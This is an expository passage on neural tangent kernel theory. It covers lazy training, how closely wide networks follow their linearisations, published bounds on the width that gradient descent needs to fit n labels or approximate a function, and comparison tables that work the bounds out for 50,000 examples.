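This regime is usually called lazy training, a name that comes from Chizat and colleagues. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) compares it to linear response in physics, where a system shifts in proportion to a small disturbance without any large rearrangement of its parts.

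### The original theorems and experiments

Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant during training in fully connected networks of any depth, in the limit where the layer widths go to infinity one after another. No real network reaches this limit, and the proof covers only a fixed stretch of training time. They also assumed a smooth activation with a bounded second derivative, though they did not expect this condition to be essential.

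Lee and colleagues removed both of these restrictions for the squared loss. In their theorem, all the hidden layers have the same width m and grow together, and the bounds hold at all times. The smallest eigenvalue λ of the infinite-width kernel must be positive, and the step size must be below 2/(λ + Λ), where Λ is the kernel's largest eigenvalue. Under these conditions, the change in the kernel and the gap between the outputs of the network and its linearisation are both at most of order 1/√m. The bound on the gap holds at any input of length at most 1, including inputs outside the training set.

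They then compared real networks with their linearisations. In one test, a ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 learned to tell horses from planes in 256 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The outputs, individual weights and loss all followed the predicted curves closely. The network's own starting kernel gave more accurate predictions than the infinite-width kernel, because a random network's kernel differs from the infinite-width limit by about 1/√m, while training changes it by only about 1/m. At width 2,048, ignoring constants, those amounts are 2% and 0.05%.

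In a second test, Lee and colleagues checked the spread between random initialisations. They trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of width 8,192 on 128 examples, and looked at the outputs for blends of two training images from different classes. The mean and variance over the 100 networks matched the formulas throughout training. A prediction that assumed only the output weights had trained was noticeably different, so the changes in the hidden weights affected the final function, even though each weight had barely moved.

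The largest test used a residual network, a common type of image network with connections that skip layers. It had 1,024 channels (the convolutional counterpart of width) in each layer and was trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Training used the squared loss, random batches of eight images, and gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. The loss and accuracy curves of the network and its linearisation again agreed well.

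The experiments by Lee and colleagues show that networks of a size people can train can be in the linear regime, but not that people usually train in it. They used small learning rates and, for the small datasets, networks chosen to be wide enough to keep the gap from the linear model small. Their conclusion that a surprising number of realistic networks may be in the linear regime is therefore stronger than their experiments support.

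### The scale of the output matters, and width only through it

Chizat and colleagues argue that width is not what makes a network lazy. Their criterion follows from a short calculation. To remove an error of length ‖e‖, the weights have to move by roughly ‖e‖/‖J‖. Over that distance the Jacobian changes by about ‖D²‖‖e‖/‖J‖, where ‖D²‖ is the size of the second derivatives. As a fraction of the Jacobian itself, this change is

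κ = ‖e‖ ‖D²‖ / ‖J‖².

Training is lazy when κ is much smaller than 1. Multiplying the network's output by a constant α multiplies both its first and second derivatives by α, so κ falls like 1/α as long as the starting error does not grow with α. Chizat and colleagues prevent that growth either by pairing neurons so that their outputs cancel at the start or by subtracting the starting function from the output.

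Even a model with a single parameter can be made lazy by scaling up its output. Let f(u) = α(u² − 1), start at u = 1, where the output is 0, and set the target output to 1. The exact solution is u = √(1 + 1/α), and the linearised model gives u = 1 + 1/(2α). With α = 1, the two solutions are 1.414 and 1.5, and the derivative of f grows by 41% between the start and the exact solution. With α = 100, they are 1.00499 and 1.00500, and the derivative grows by 0.5%.

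For a network with one hidden layer and a factor a in front of the sum, ‖J‖² is about ma² and ‖D²‖ is about a, so κ is about 1/(ma) if the output starts near zero. With the usual factor a = 1/√m, κ is about 1/√m, so training becomes lazier as the network widens. With the critical factor a = 1/m, κ stays of order 1. Widening makes training lazier under the factor 1/√m because it also increases the output scale relative to that of a network with the factor 1/m.

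Chizat and colleagues showed the effect at a fixed network size with a student-teacher experiment. The teacher was a ReLU network with two input coordinates and three hidden neurons, which labelled 15 points on a circle. The student was a ReLU network with 20 hidden neurons, trained to reproduce those labels. The researchers varied only τ, the standard deviation of the student's starting weights. Doubling τ doubles the weights in both layers, so it multiplies the scale of the output by four. When τ was small, the student's neurons moved far and lined up with the teacher's three directions, but when τ was large, they hardly moved. The training loss ended near zero in both cases.

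Simon and colleagues reproduced the experiment with 200 student neurons and the factor α/200 in front of the sum. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grew and clustered around the teacher's directions. With α = 30, they barely moved while the loss fell. The usual factor 1/√200 corresponds to an α of about 14, so the output scale was only about twice the usual in the lazy run (α = 30) and about 1/140 of the usual in the run with α = 0.1.

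Both versions are toy problems, chosen so that the weights can be drawn on a plane. Chizat and colleagues also tried VGG-11, a standard image network with eleven layers, on CIFAR-10. They widened it eightfold and set α to ten million. Nearly every ReLU neuron then stayed active for the same images as at the start, which is strong evidence of linear behaviour. The network reached only 61% accuracy on its own training images, against 99.9% under standard training, even though the linearised problem has far more unknowns than equations. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a badly conditioned kernel, whose smallest eigenvalues are tiny compared with its largest. Errors along the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues barely shrink in any practical amount of training, although weights that remove them exist.

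Width still matters for whether a nearby fit exists. A small network with a large α is lazy, but if it has fewer parameters than training points, its Jacobian cannot have n independent rows, so it can't fit some labels by small moves. For gradient descent to reach a nearby fit, the network needs both enough independent parameters and a large enough output scale. Widening a network in the standard convention provides both.

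Chizat and colleagues accept that networks with the standard initialisation become lazy when all their layers widen without limit. They add that few other initialisations are usable for very wide networks with more than one hidden layer, because with other variances the first gradients explode or vanish. They claim that networks which perform well are far from this limit, which has to be tested by measurement.

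### Classification losses

The squared loss reaches zero at a finite distance from the start. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss instead. The network gives each class a score called a logit, softmax turns these into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. That probability reaches 1 only if the logits are infinitely far apart, so gradient descent keeps moving the weights away from the start, however well the network classifies the data.

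With two classes and one training example, the loss is log(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the logit of the correct class minus the other. If the kernel is constant and equal to 1, training from z = 0 takes time z + exp(z) − 1 to reach a given z, and the weights move a distance z. Reaching z = 2 takes about 8 units of time, and reaching z = 10 takes about 22,000. The weights slow down but never stop moving, so no single output scale keeps the network lazy for unlimited training. For any training time fixed in advance, a large enough scale does, by a theorem of Chizat and colleagues that does not need the squared loss.

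Lee and colleagues saw this when they trained on all 50,000 handwritten digits with cross-entropy. Some logits kept growing. If the network and its linearisation already differed noticeably before this steady growth began, the gap became much larger later.

Plenk and colleagues identify two conditions that restore the linear picture for all times. One is a penalty of (β/2) times the squared distance of the weights from their initialisation, rather than from zero as in ordinary weight decay. Gradient descent with small steps never increases the sum of loss and penalty, which starts at the initial loss L₀. The penalty therefore never exceeds L₀, and the weights stay within √(2L₀/β) of their initialisation at any width. This bound can be large. A network that starts by giving ten classes equal probabilities has a loss of 2.3 per example, so with 1,000 examples and β = 0.1 the bound is about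 215. But it stays fixed as the width grows, while the second derivatives shrink, so the linearisation becomes accurate. The drawback is that the trained network no longer minimises the cross-entropy itself.

The other condition is that the training targets give every class a positive probability. The best logits are then finite even without a penalty. Label smoothing, a common technique, meets this condition by replacing a target of 100% for the correct class with something like 90%. With two classes, a target of 90% requires z = 2.2 and a target of 99% requires z = 4.6.

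Under either condition, the gap between the network and its linearisation is at most of order (log m)^c/√m, at every input and at all times. For label smoothing with the ordinary softmax, the guarantee covers the predicted probabilities but not the raw logits, because adding the same number to all the logits leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

With cross-entropy loss, there are still weights near the initialisation that classify every training example correctly. Correct classification only requires each z to be positive, and weights that give z = 1 on every example are as close to the initialisation as weights that fit any other bounded labels. Reaching a lower loss requires moving further. A cross-entropy of 0.001 on every example requires z to be about 6.9, so if the network's output starts at zero, the linearised network has to move 6.9 times as far as it does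 for z = 1.

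## How wide is wide enough: guarantees for gradient descent

Lee and colleagues prove that training is nearly linear above some minimum width, but they don't specify that width. Other theorists have calculated widths that guarantee gradient descent fits n labels while staying close to its initial weights. These widths depend on n and on the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, and the early ones are far larger than those of any real network.

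### A proof that looks circular

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, study a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, in the unit-variance convention. Each output weight is fixed at +1 or −1 at random, and training minimises half the squared loss by changing only the hidden weights. Every input has length 1, the labels are bounded by a constant, and no two inputs are equal or negatives of each other.

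The squares of the output weights are all 1, so the tangent kernel takes a simple form:

K(x, x′) = (x · x′) × (the share of neurons active at both x and x′).

This kernel can change only when a neuron switches on or off at a training point. Du and colleagues first show that λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel's infinite-width version, is positive. The gradient of the output at xₛ jumps when a neuron's weights cross the plane w · xₛ = 0. Different inputs have different planes, so at some weights only the gradient for xₛ jumps. No combination of the other gradients can cancel that jump, so the gradients are linearly independent and λ is positive.

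The proof then needs the kernel to stay well conditioned, meaning that its smallest eigenvalue stays above λ/2. Two facts bear on this.

1. If no neuron's weight vector has moved further than some radius R, the kernel is still well conditioned. Here R is a small constant times δλ/n², and δ is the failure probability that the theorem allows.
2. As long as the kernel is well conditioned, the length of the error vector shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λt/2). Each neuron moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) times that length, so its total move is at most R′ = 2√n‖e(0)‖/(λ√m). (Du and colleagues drop the factor 2, which makes no difference to the result.)

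Small weight movements keep the kernel well conditioned, which in turn keeps the movements small. Zhao calls such logic "circular unless handled carefully". As in Zhao's general argument, the circularity is avoided because training starts with no movement, so the bounds can be extended forward in time. This requires R′, the farthest a neuron can move while the kernel is well conditioned, to be smaller than R, the movement up to which the kernel is guaranteed to stay well conditioned. A large enough width ensures this, because R′ shrinks as the width grows and R does not. No neuron can then get as far as R, since the kernel would have been well conditioned until that moment and the neuron could have moved only R′. The error therefore decays to zero.

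### Why few neurons switch, and where n⁶ comes from

The first fact depends on how many neurons a short move can switch. Since x has length 1, moving w by at most R can switch a neuron at x only if w · x started within R of zero. The starting value of w · x is a standard Gaussian, whose density never exceeds 0.4, so this happens with probability at most 0.8R. If R is 0.001, on average fewer than one neuron in 1,250 can switch at any given input.

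This count uses only the starting weights, so it covers at once every set of weights within R of the start, including the trained weights. A count for one fixed set of weights would not be enough, because the trained weights depend on the random start.

A kernel entry changes on average by at most 1.6R, since a switch at either input can affect it. Du and colleagues add up the changes in all n² entries as if they all pushed the smallest eigenvalue down together, and this is why R has to be as small as λ/n². Requiring R′ < R then gives a width of order

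n⁵‖e(0)‖² / (λ⁴δ²).

The squared starting error is typically of order n, and at most of order n/δ with probability 1 − δ, so the required width is of order n⁶/(λ⁴δ³). Four of the six powers of n come from adding up the kernel entries, one from the bound on a neuron's speed and one from the starting error. Lowering the failure probability δ from 10% to 1% multiplies the required width by a thousand.

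The constants matter too. For two perpendicular inputs, an error of (1, −1) and a 10% failure probability, the steps above need about 17 million neurons.

The same width, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough for training both layers. The same width is also enough for gradient descent with finite steps, as long as the step size is of order λ/n². Reaching a loss of ε then takes about (n²/λ²) log(1/ε) steps.

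Du and colleagues tested the mechanism on 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions with random labels. Wider networks converged faster, fewer of their neurons switched on or off, and the neuron that moved furthest moved less. These results support the argument but don't test the n⁶ width requirement, because n⁶ is 10¹⁸ here and a network that wide can't be trained. The proof uses only the simplest probability bounds, and Du and colleagues expected more advanced ones to reduce the required width.

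### The distance from both sides

*Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) bounds the distance from the start to the nearest exact fit, and to the fit that gradient descent finds, for any model with the squared loss. A bound on each neuron's move gives neither distance. Suppose that the Jacobian's singular values, which are the square roots of the tangent kernel's eigenvalues, lie between α and β throughout a region around the start. (These are unrelated to the output scale α and the penalty β used earlier.) Then every exact fit in the region is at least ‖e(0)‖/β from the start, and gradient descent with small enough steps finds one within ‖e(0)‖/α.

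The lower bound holds because the outputs change by at most β per unit of distance and have to change by ‖e(0)‖ in total. The upper bound is simple to derive when the steps are infinitesimal. The weights move at speed ‖Jᵀe‖, and the length of the error, ‖e‖, falls at the rate ‖Jᵀe‖²/‖e‖. The error therefore shrinks by ‖Jᵀe‖/‖e‖ ≥ α per unit of distance, so the path is no longer than ‖e(0)‖/α.

The two-input example reaches both ends of this range.

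| Angle between inputs | Error to remove | Lower bound ‖e‖/β | Actual move | Upper bound ‖e‖/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | (1, 1) | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.54 |
| 90° | (1, −1) | 1.31 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 10° | (1, 1) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 6.9 |
| 10° | (√2, 0) | 1.01 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 10° | (1, −1) | 1.01 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

*All weights trained, unit-variance convention, infinite-width kernel. All the errors have length √2.*

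Zhao's form of the argument bounded the path length by 47 for the error (1, −1) at 10 degrees, and the new bound removes all of that slack. With larger steps, the guarantee weakens to 4‖e(0)‖/α, or 27.5 in this case. Gradient descent therefore ends within a factor of β/α of the nearest fit, or four times that with the larger steps. Adding training points can only raise β and lower α, and the starting error grows like √n, so with more data the bound on the path length grows and the guarantee becomes looser.

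Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove a similar result for stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random training example per step. The weights again stay within a multiple of ‖e(0)‖/α of their initial values, but the multiple is about 40 for 90% confidence.

Their theorem also requires the network to be wide enough that the Jacobian's smallest singular value stays at least α within a distance 4‖e(0)‖/α of the initialisation. If this value starts at 2α and the Jacobian changes by at most C per unit of distance, the condition holds when C‖e(0)‖/α² is at most 1/4. This ratio has the same form as Chizat and colleagues' measure of laziness κ, but with the smallest singular value in place of the Jacobian's overall size. A network can therefore be lazy by κ and still fail this test if its kernel is badly conditioned.

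For one hidden layer with a smooth activation and evenly spread inputs, C is about √(n/(dm)), the error is about √n and α² is about λ. The condition becomes md ≳ n²/λ², where md is the number of hidden weights. If λ doesn't shrink as n grows, about n² hidden weights are enough.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's guarantee holds for any number of neurons, even one, when the number of examples n is at most the input dimension d and the activation's slope stays between two positive constants. A set of 50,000 small colour photographs with 3,072 coordinates each is far outside this case. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also note that in practice about n parameters seem to be enough, and they call the difference from their result "a huge gap".

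### Later reductions

Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022) report in *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* that Song and Yang (2019) reduced the width required for ReLU networks with the squared loss from n⁶/λ⁴ to n⁴/λ⁴. The title of Song and Yang's paper refers to a quadratic bound, but Munteanu and colleagues point out that this bound needs well-spread inputs and an extra assumption about the random kernel. Their own bound is n²/λ² for any inputs, up to logarithmic factors.

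They start the neurons in cancelling pairs and drop the factor 1/√m in front of the sum. Without the pairing, dropping the factor would make the starting outputs about √m times larger, and the larger error would cancel the benefit. With the pairing, each neuron has to move only about n/(λm) instead of n/(λ√m). A sharper count of switching neurons also lets R grow from λ/n² to λ/n. Part of the saving in width therefore comes from increasing the output scale, which Chizat and colleagues identified as the cause of laziness.

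*Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) counts parameters instead of neurons. It credits *Towards moderate overparameterization* with a bound of order n² for training the hidden layer, and proves one of order n^(3/2) for training both layers. The n^(3/2) bound requires a smooth activation, evenly spread inputs, and a vector of all labels with length at most 1. By comparison, 50,000 labels of size 1 form a vector of length about 224.

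The smallest count in their comparison is of order n. It comes from Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), for deep networks in which gradient descent changes only the last layer, which is the frozen-feature problem again. Munteanu and colleagues interpret this work more narrowly, as showing that every network of nearly linear width can fit some dataset, but not that it can fit every dataset.

For deep networks with all layers trained, the early bounds are much worse. Song and colleagues cite a bound of order n²⁴L¹² parameters from Allen-Zhu and colleagues, where L is the number of layers, and an improvement to n⁸L¹² by Zou and Gu. For 50,000 examples, n²⁴ is about 6 × 10¹¹².

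### Classification with a margin

A classifier only needs the correct sign at each training point, so theorists replace λ with a margin γ, which depends on the labels. The margin is defined for the infinitely wide linearised network, whose weights may move a total distance of at most 1, with no neuron moving more than its equal share. It is the largest amount by which such a move can push all n outputs towards their correct signs at once. If γ is positive, the data are separable in this sense, and a move of length 1/γ puts every output on the correct side by at least 1.

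According to Munteanu and colleagues, Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that a width of order (log n)/γ⁸ is enough for the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. The paired start reduces this to (log n)/γ². The remaining width is needed because a network with m random neurons reproduces the infinite-width margin at each point with a sampling error of about 1/√m, and this error has to stay below γ at all n points.

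For a fixed γ, the width grows only like log n, but γ can shrink as n grows. Ji and Telgarsky showed that when the labels are random, γ is at most of order 1/√n. The width (log n)/γ² is then at least of order n log n, and (log n)/γ⁸ is at least of order n⁴ log n. The logarithmic widths therefore apply only to labels that the kernel can separate with a large margin γ.

The table applies each bound to 50,000 examples.

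| Result | Requirement | Main conditions | For n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | width n⁶/λ⁴ | ReLU, squared loss, no parallel inputs | 1.6 × 10²⁸ neurons |
| Song and Yang | width n⁴/λ⁴ | as above | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ neurons |
| Munteanu and colleagues | width n²/λ² | as above, paired start, larger output scale | 2.5 × 10⁹ neurons |
| *Towards moderate overparameterization* | n² parameters | evenly spread inputs, hidden layer trained | 2.5 × 10⁹ parameters (about 810,000 neurons) |
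| Song and colleagues | n^(3/2) parameters | smooth activation, evenly spread inputs, short label vector | 1.1 × 10⁷ parameters (about 3,600 neurons) |
| Kawaguchi and Huang | n parameters | last layer trained | 50,000 parameters |
| Ji and Telgarsky | width (log n)/γ⁸ | logistic loss, margin γ | 1.1 × 10⁹ neurons if γ = 0.1 |
| Munteanu and colleagues | width (log n)/γ² | logistic loss, margin γ, paired start | 1,100 neurons if γ = 0.1 |

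*Constants, failure probabilities and most logarithms left out, and λ set to 1. Neuron counts in brackets assume inputs with 3,072 coordinates.*

Setting λ to 1 makes the required widths in the first three rows too small. The diagonal entries of the kernel are all 1/2, so its eigenvalues average 1/2 and the smallest, λ, can't be larger than that. It is much smaller when some inputs are close together. A single pair of inputs one degree apart forces λ below 0.0029, which raises the width in the first row to about 2 × 10³⁸ and the width in the third to about 3 × 10¹⁴.

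λ shrinks as the training set grows, which raises the required width further. For n points spread at random over a sphere in three dimensions, the smallest gap is of order 1/n, so λ is at most of that order and n⁶/λ⁴ grows at least like n¹⁰. In *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) cite a proof that λ tends to zero as the training set grows, and therefore call it a strong assumption that λ is positive.

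They work with the margin γ instead and prove that a width of order L¹⁶/γ⁸, up to logarithms, is enough for ReLU networks with L layers. The best previous bound for such networks had L²² in place of L¹⁶. Their proof compares the trained network with a reference network that already has a low loss. Gradient descent stays within a distance √F of the reference, where F is the reference's squared distance from the start plus a term for its loss. The proof requires a width of order F⁴.

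For separable data, a reference with a loss of about 1/T lies roughly (log T)/γ from the start, where T is the number of training steps. F is then about 1/γ² up to logarithms, so F⁴ is about 1/γ⁸. With five layers and γ = 0.1, the bound comes to about 10¹⁹ neurons. The reduction from γ⁻⁸ to γ⁻² does not obviously carry over to deep networks because, as Li and colleagues note, Ji and Telgarsky's argument relies on a scaling property of networks with one hidden layer.

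### Labels that suit the kernel

For the squared loss, the bounds in λ hold even for the worst labels, whose error lies entirely along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, tested whether real labels are like this. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The guaranteed loss, which shrinks at a rate set by λ, barely fell, while the actual loss fell quickly.

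They then split the labels and the starting errors into components along the kernel's eigenvectors. Apart from the few largest eigenvalues, the squared component of the labels was roughly proportional to the square of the eigenvalue. The squared component of the starting error was roughly proportional to the eigenvalue itself. Both patterns persisted throughout training, in a convolutional and a fully connected network. But each measurement used a kernel for only 100 images, so the test did not cover the much smaller eigenvalues of a kernel for all 50,000 images.

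Two close inputs show why this happens. Marreddy and Liu assume that the labels differ by at most a constant times the angle θ between the inputs, so the error has only a small component along (1, −1). If the network starts at zero and the labels are θ/2 and −θ/2, the weights have to move 0.60 at 10 degrees, compared with 6.9 for the error (1, −1). At one degree they have to move 0.23, compared with 26. The move now gets shorter as the inputs get closer, because the label difference shrinks like θ while the square root of the eigenvalue shrinks only like √θ.

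The same pattern affects the distance to the nearest fit for a whole dataset. The squared length of the minimum-norm correction is the sum, over the eigenvectors, of the squared error component divided by the eigenvalue. If the squared components are c times the eigenvalues, each of the n eigenvectors adds c, and the total is cn however small the smallest eigenvalue λ is. With random labels, the components are about equal, so the smallest eigenvalues dominate the sum.

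Using this alignment, Marreddy and Liu prove upper and lower bounds on the training loss that depend on every eigenvalue of the kernel and closely follow the measured curve. This improves the predicted training speed but not the required width, which still grows like 1/λ^(6L+4) for L hidden layers because the proof uses λ to bound how far the weights move. With five hidden layers and λ = 0.01, that factor alone is 10⁶⁸. Their alignment result suggests that the weights move much less than this bound allows, so the theorem probably requires far more width than their networks need.

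### What the network needs and what the proofs need

Fitting some data sets takes a minimum width, whatever the weights are and however they are found. Munteanu and colleagues place n points evenly around a circle and label them alternately +1 and −1. They then pull the circle into a diamond, which doesn't change the sign of any output in a ReLU network without biases. Along each side of the diamond, the output is piecewise linear and can bend only where a neuron switches on or off. Any three neighbouring points on a side need at least one bend, because their labels alternate, and each neuron switches at only two places around the diamond. Fitting the labels therefore takes at least about n/6 neurons, or roughly 8,300 for 50,000 points.

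Staying near the initialisation takes slightly more neurons in this example. The linearised network can separate four neighbouring points only if some neuron switches among them at initialisation. Each random neuron does this for a given group with probability of order 1/n. Covering every group is therefore a coupon collector's problem, which takes about n log n random neurons. With fewer, gradient descent might still succeed, but the tangent-kernel argument can't prove it.

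The gap between these lower bounds and (log n)/γ² has not been closed in general. In two dimensions, Munteanu and colleagues reach (log n)/γ with a better choice of reference move. In higher dimensions, they conjecture that 1/γ² is necessary, up to logarithmic factors.

The circle is a hard case because its points have only two coordinates. For n inputs spread over a sphere in d dimensions, Munteanu and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Daniely that about n/d neurons can memorise all but a small fraction of random labels. Such a network has about n parameters, roughly the minimum needed to fit n arbitrary labels. For 50,000 colour photographs, n/d is about 17 neurons.

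The powers of n above this level come from the proofs and from the standard output scale. Part of the n² in Munteanu and colleagues' bound comes from checking the random kernel matrix entry by entry. For frozen features, *Towards moderate overparameterization* treats the matrix as a whole, which reduces the width required at that step to about n/λ neurons, up to logarithms. The rest of the n² keeps the neurons from switching during training, which a larger output scale can also do. For the photographs, a network of 20 neurons with a smooth activation has more parameters than there are labels, so it could in principle be wide enough at a large output scale, but the smallest eigenvalue would be so small that training would take impractically long.

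## The width needed to match a whole function

A network of finite width can normally match a whole function f, as opposed to n labels, only up to some error. This error is the root-mean-square difference between the network and f over a region of inputs. The required width therefore depends on how quickly f varies, the input dimension d and the acceptable error, but not on the number of training points.

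### A displacement for every possible neuron

Ji, Telgarsky and Xian (2019), in *Neural tangent kernels, transportation mappings, and universal approximation*, prove that a wide enough ReLU network can approximate any continuous function while its weights stay near their initial values. They move only the hidden weights and biases, and fix each output weight at a random sign. Before drawing any neurons, they define a rule T that gives a displacement for every possible initial weight vector.

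A linear target shows how such a rule works. Suppose the target is f(x) = u · x, where u has length 1, and the network has no biases and uses the unit-variance convention. Every neuron moves by 2u/√m if its output sign is +1 and by −2u/√m if its output sign is −1. At any input where the neuron is active, this changes the output by 2(u · x)/m, because the sign of the movement cancels the output sign. About half of all random neurons are active at any given input, so the changes add up to about u · x. The active share differs from one half by about 1/(2√m), which makes the relative error about 1/√m. At width 10,000, each neuron moves by 0.02 and the change in output is typically within 1% of the target, both at training points and at other inputs. The total distance moved is 2 at every width.

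In general, a neuron that starts at w with sign s moves by sT(w)/√m. To first order, the output at x changes by the average, over all m neurons, of T(w) · x for active neurons and 0 for the others. (With biases, x gets an extra coordinate equal to 1.) This average approaches its expected value as m grows, so the rule only has to satisfy

f(x) = E[ T(w) · x · 1{w · x ≥ 0} ],

where the last factor is 1 if the neuron is active at x and 0 if not. The rule T does not depend on the width. A wider network just samples it more often, so each neuron has a smaller share of the work. If B is the longest displacement in the rule, the sampling error is of order B/√m.

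The random function that the network computes before training is harder to deal with here than in the case of n labels. For frozen features, the part of the starting weights that affects n outputs has a length of about √n in the unit-variance convention, so the weights must move further to erase the starting function at more inputs. Ji and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the output by a small number ε, which shrinks the starting function to about ε√d, but each neuron then has to move up to B/(ε√m). Starting the neurons in cancelling pairs would remove the starting function without this larger movement.

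### The rates of Ji, Telgarsky and Xian

Let ε now also be the acceptable error, and let δ be a distance over which f changes by at most ε. For example, if f has slope at most 1, δ can equal ε.

The construction has three steps:

1. Blur f slightly, over a distance of about δ/√d. This changes it by at most about 2ε.
2. Write the blurred function as a sum of cosine waves, using its Fourier transform.
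3. Build each wave out of step functions. Moving only a neuron's bias adds a step to the output, because the change is the same at every input where the neuron is active and zero elsewhere.

The resulting rule moves only the biases and gives a width of order d^(5d+9)/(ε¹⁰δ^(10(d+1))) up to logarithms, or roughly 1/δ^(10d). Nearly the same proof gives a width of d^(d+2)/(ε²δ^(2d+2)), or roughly 1/δ^(2d), for a ReLU network whose weights can be anywhere.

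| Input dimension | Near the start, 1/δ^(10d) | Free weights, 1/δ^(2d) | Near the start, full formula | Free weights, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10²⁰ | 10⁴ | 5 × 10⁴⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| 10 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁷⁹ | 10³⁶ |

*Neurons sufficient for δ = ε = 0.1, without constants and logarithms.*

Even at these widths, the solution may not be close to the initial weights. At the theorem's width, m = (B/ε)², the bound on how far each neuron moves, B/(ε√m), equals 1, while a neuron's initial weight vector has length about √(d+1), which is 1.7 for two inputs. Reducing the bound to 0.01 takes 10,000 times as many neurons.

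Both rates are upper bounds, so the gap between 10d and 2d does not prove that networks near their initialisation need more neurons. Much of the gap comes from the proof. The target needs some neurons with large biases, which are rare under a Gaussian initialisation, so the rule moves each of them further, by a factor of e^(b²/2) for a bias of size b. A network with free weights can have more of these neurons instead. The factor e^(b²/2) accounts for four of the five powers of 1/δ^(d+1) in B. Expanding the same formula more carefully, for small δ and fixed d, leaves only two of those four and lowers the exponent from 10d to about 6d. Ji and colleagues cite an earlier result by Francis Bach for random features on a sphere, which under some further conditions needs only about 1/δ^(d/2) neurons. They leave open whether there is a genuine gap.

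### Which functions are cheap

If a rule T produces f exactly, the total distance the weights move is the square root of the average of ‖T(wⱼ)‖² over the m neurons. As the network widens, this approaches the root-mean-square length of T, which doesn't depend on m. Many rules can produce the same f, and the smallest root-mean-square length among them is the norm of f in the kernel's function space, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. If this norm is finite, a network can get as close to f as one likes while the total distance stays bounded. For the linear target above, the norm is 2.

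The norm also limits how far the weights must move to fit the labels. If the labels come from a function with norm 2 and the output starts at zero, the rule for that function fits every label at once, apart from sampling error. In the wide limit, the nearest fit is therefore at most 2 from the initial weights, however many training points there are. If the labels come from a function outside the space, this distance grows without limit as points are added.

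For ReLU networks on a bounded region, the space is the Sobolev space of order (d + 3)/2. *Integral Representations of Sobolev Spaces via ReLU^k Activation Function* (Liu, Mao and Xu, 2025) proves that weighted averages of random ReLU neurons, with weights of finite mean square, are exactly the functions whose derivatives up to that order have finite mean square. For half-integer orders, the definition interpolates between whole orders. *Divergence-free Linearized Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same result to solve for the output weights by least squares. Step functions give the larger space of order (d + 1)/2, so a network can reach somewhat rougher functions by moving its hidden weights and biases than by moving its output weights.

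The required smoothness grows with the input dimension. A target with two inputs needs 1.5 derivatives for a network of modest width to match it, while a target with 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a small greyscale image, needs about 392.

For example, the root-mean-square size of a wave's derivatives of order s grows in proportion to the frequency to the power s, so doubling a high frequency multiplies the norm by 2^s.

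| Input dimension | Distance, output weights only | Distance, all weights | Width needed to keep each neuron's move the same, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 4 | × 2 | × 4 |
| 2 | × 5.7 | × 2.8 | × 8 |
| 10 | × 91 | × 45 | × 2,048 |

*Effect of doubling the frequency of a wave that is already rapid.*

Some simple functions are outside the space. A single ReLU neuron, max(0, u · x + b), has a kink along a plane, so it has mean-square derivatives only up to orders below 1.5. That is smooth enough to be in the space when there is one input, but with two or more inputs its norm is infinite, even though a network with free weights can represent it with one neuron.

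A network can still approximate such a function. Sun and Gilbert (2018) prove in *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features* that the kernel's function space is universal, meaning it contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous target. But as the approximations get closer to a target outside the space, their norms grow without limit, and so does the distance the weights have to move. Sun and Gilbert also show that composing two functions from the space can give one that is much harder to approximate. In their experiments on such targets, networks with one more layer did better than both random ReLU features and fully trained networks with one hidden layer.

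### Later results on the gap

Liu and colleagues answer part of the question that Ji and colleagues left open. They fix the hidden weights and adjust only the output weights. If a target has r mean-square derivatives, with r at most (d + 3)/2, the error falls like m^(−r/d). This rate requires hidden weights spread evenly over all directions. Random weights are spread nearly evenly, so the rate is worse by only a logarithmic factor. Liu and colleagues conclude that random hidden weights work because they are spread out, and that the randomness contributes nothing.

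Targets with slope at most 1 have r = 1, so the width needed for an error of δ with d inputs is about 1/δ^d. For δ = 0.1, this is 100 neurons with two inputs and 10¹⁰ with ten.

Mao, Siegel and Xu (2024), in *Approximation Rates for Shallow ReLU^k Neural Networks on Sobolev Spaces*, show that m^(−r/d) is also the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, for networks whose hidden weights can be adjusted. Adjusting the hidden weights therefore hardly reduces the width needed to fit every target in such a class.

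The output weights found this way also have to be close to their starting values. Liu and colleagues bound the length of the vector of these weights by a constant times the norm of the target divided by √m, with the starting vector scaled to length 1. A target with slope at most 1 can have an infinite norm, but blurring it over a distance δ changes it by at most δ and reduces the norm to about δ^(−(d+1)/2). If the network starts at zero output, a width of about 1/δ^(d+1) then keeps the change in the output weights no longer than the starting vector, and 100 times that width keeps it to a tenth of that length. For δ = 0.1, this gives about 10⁵ neurons with two inputs and 10¹³ with ten, leaving out constants that depend on d. The first theorem gave 5 × 10⁴⁵ and 10¹⁷⁹.

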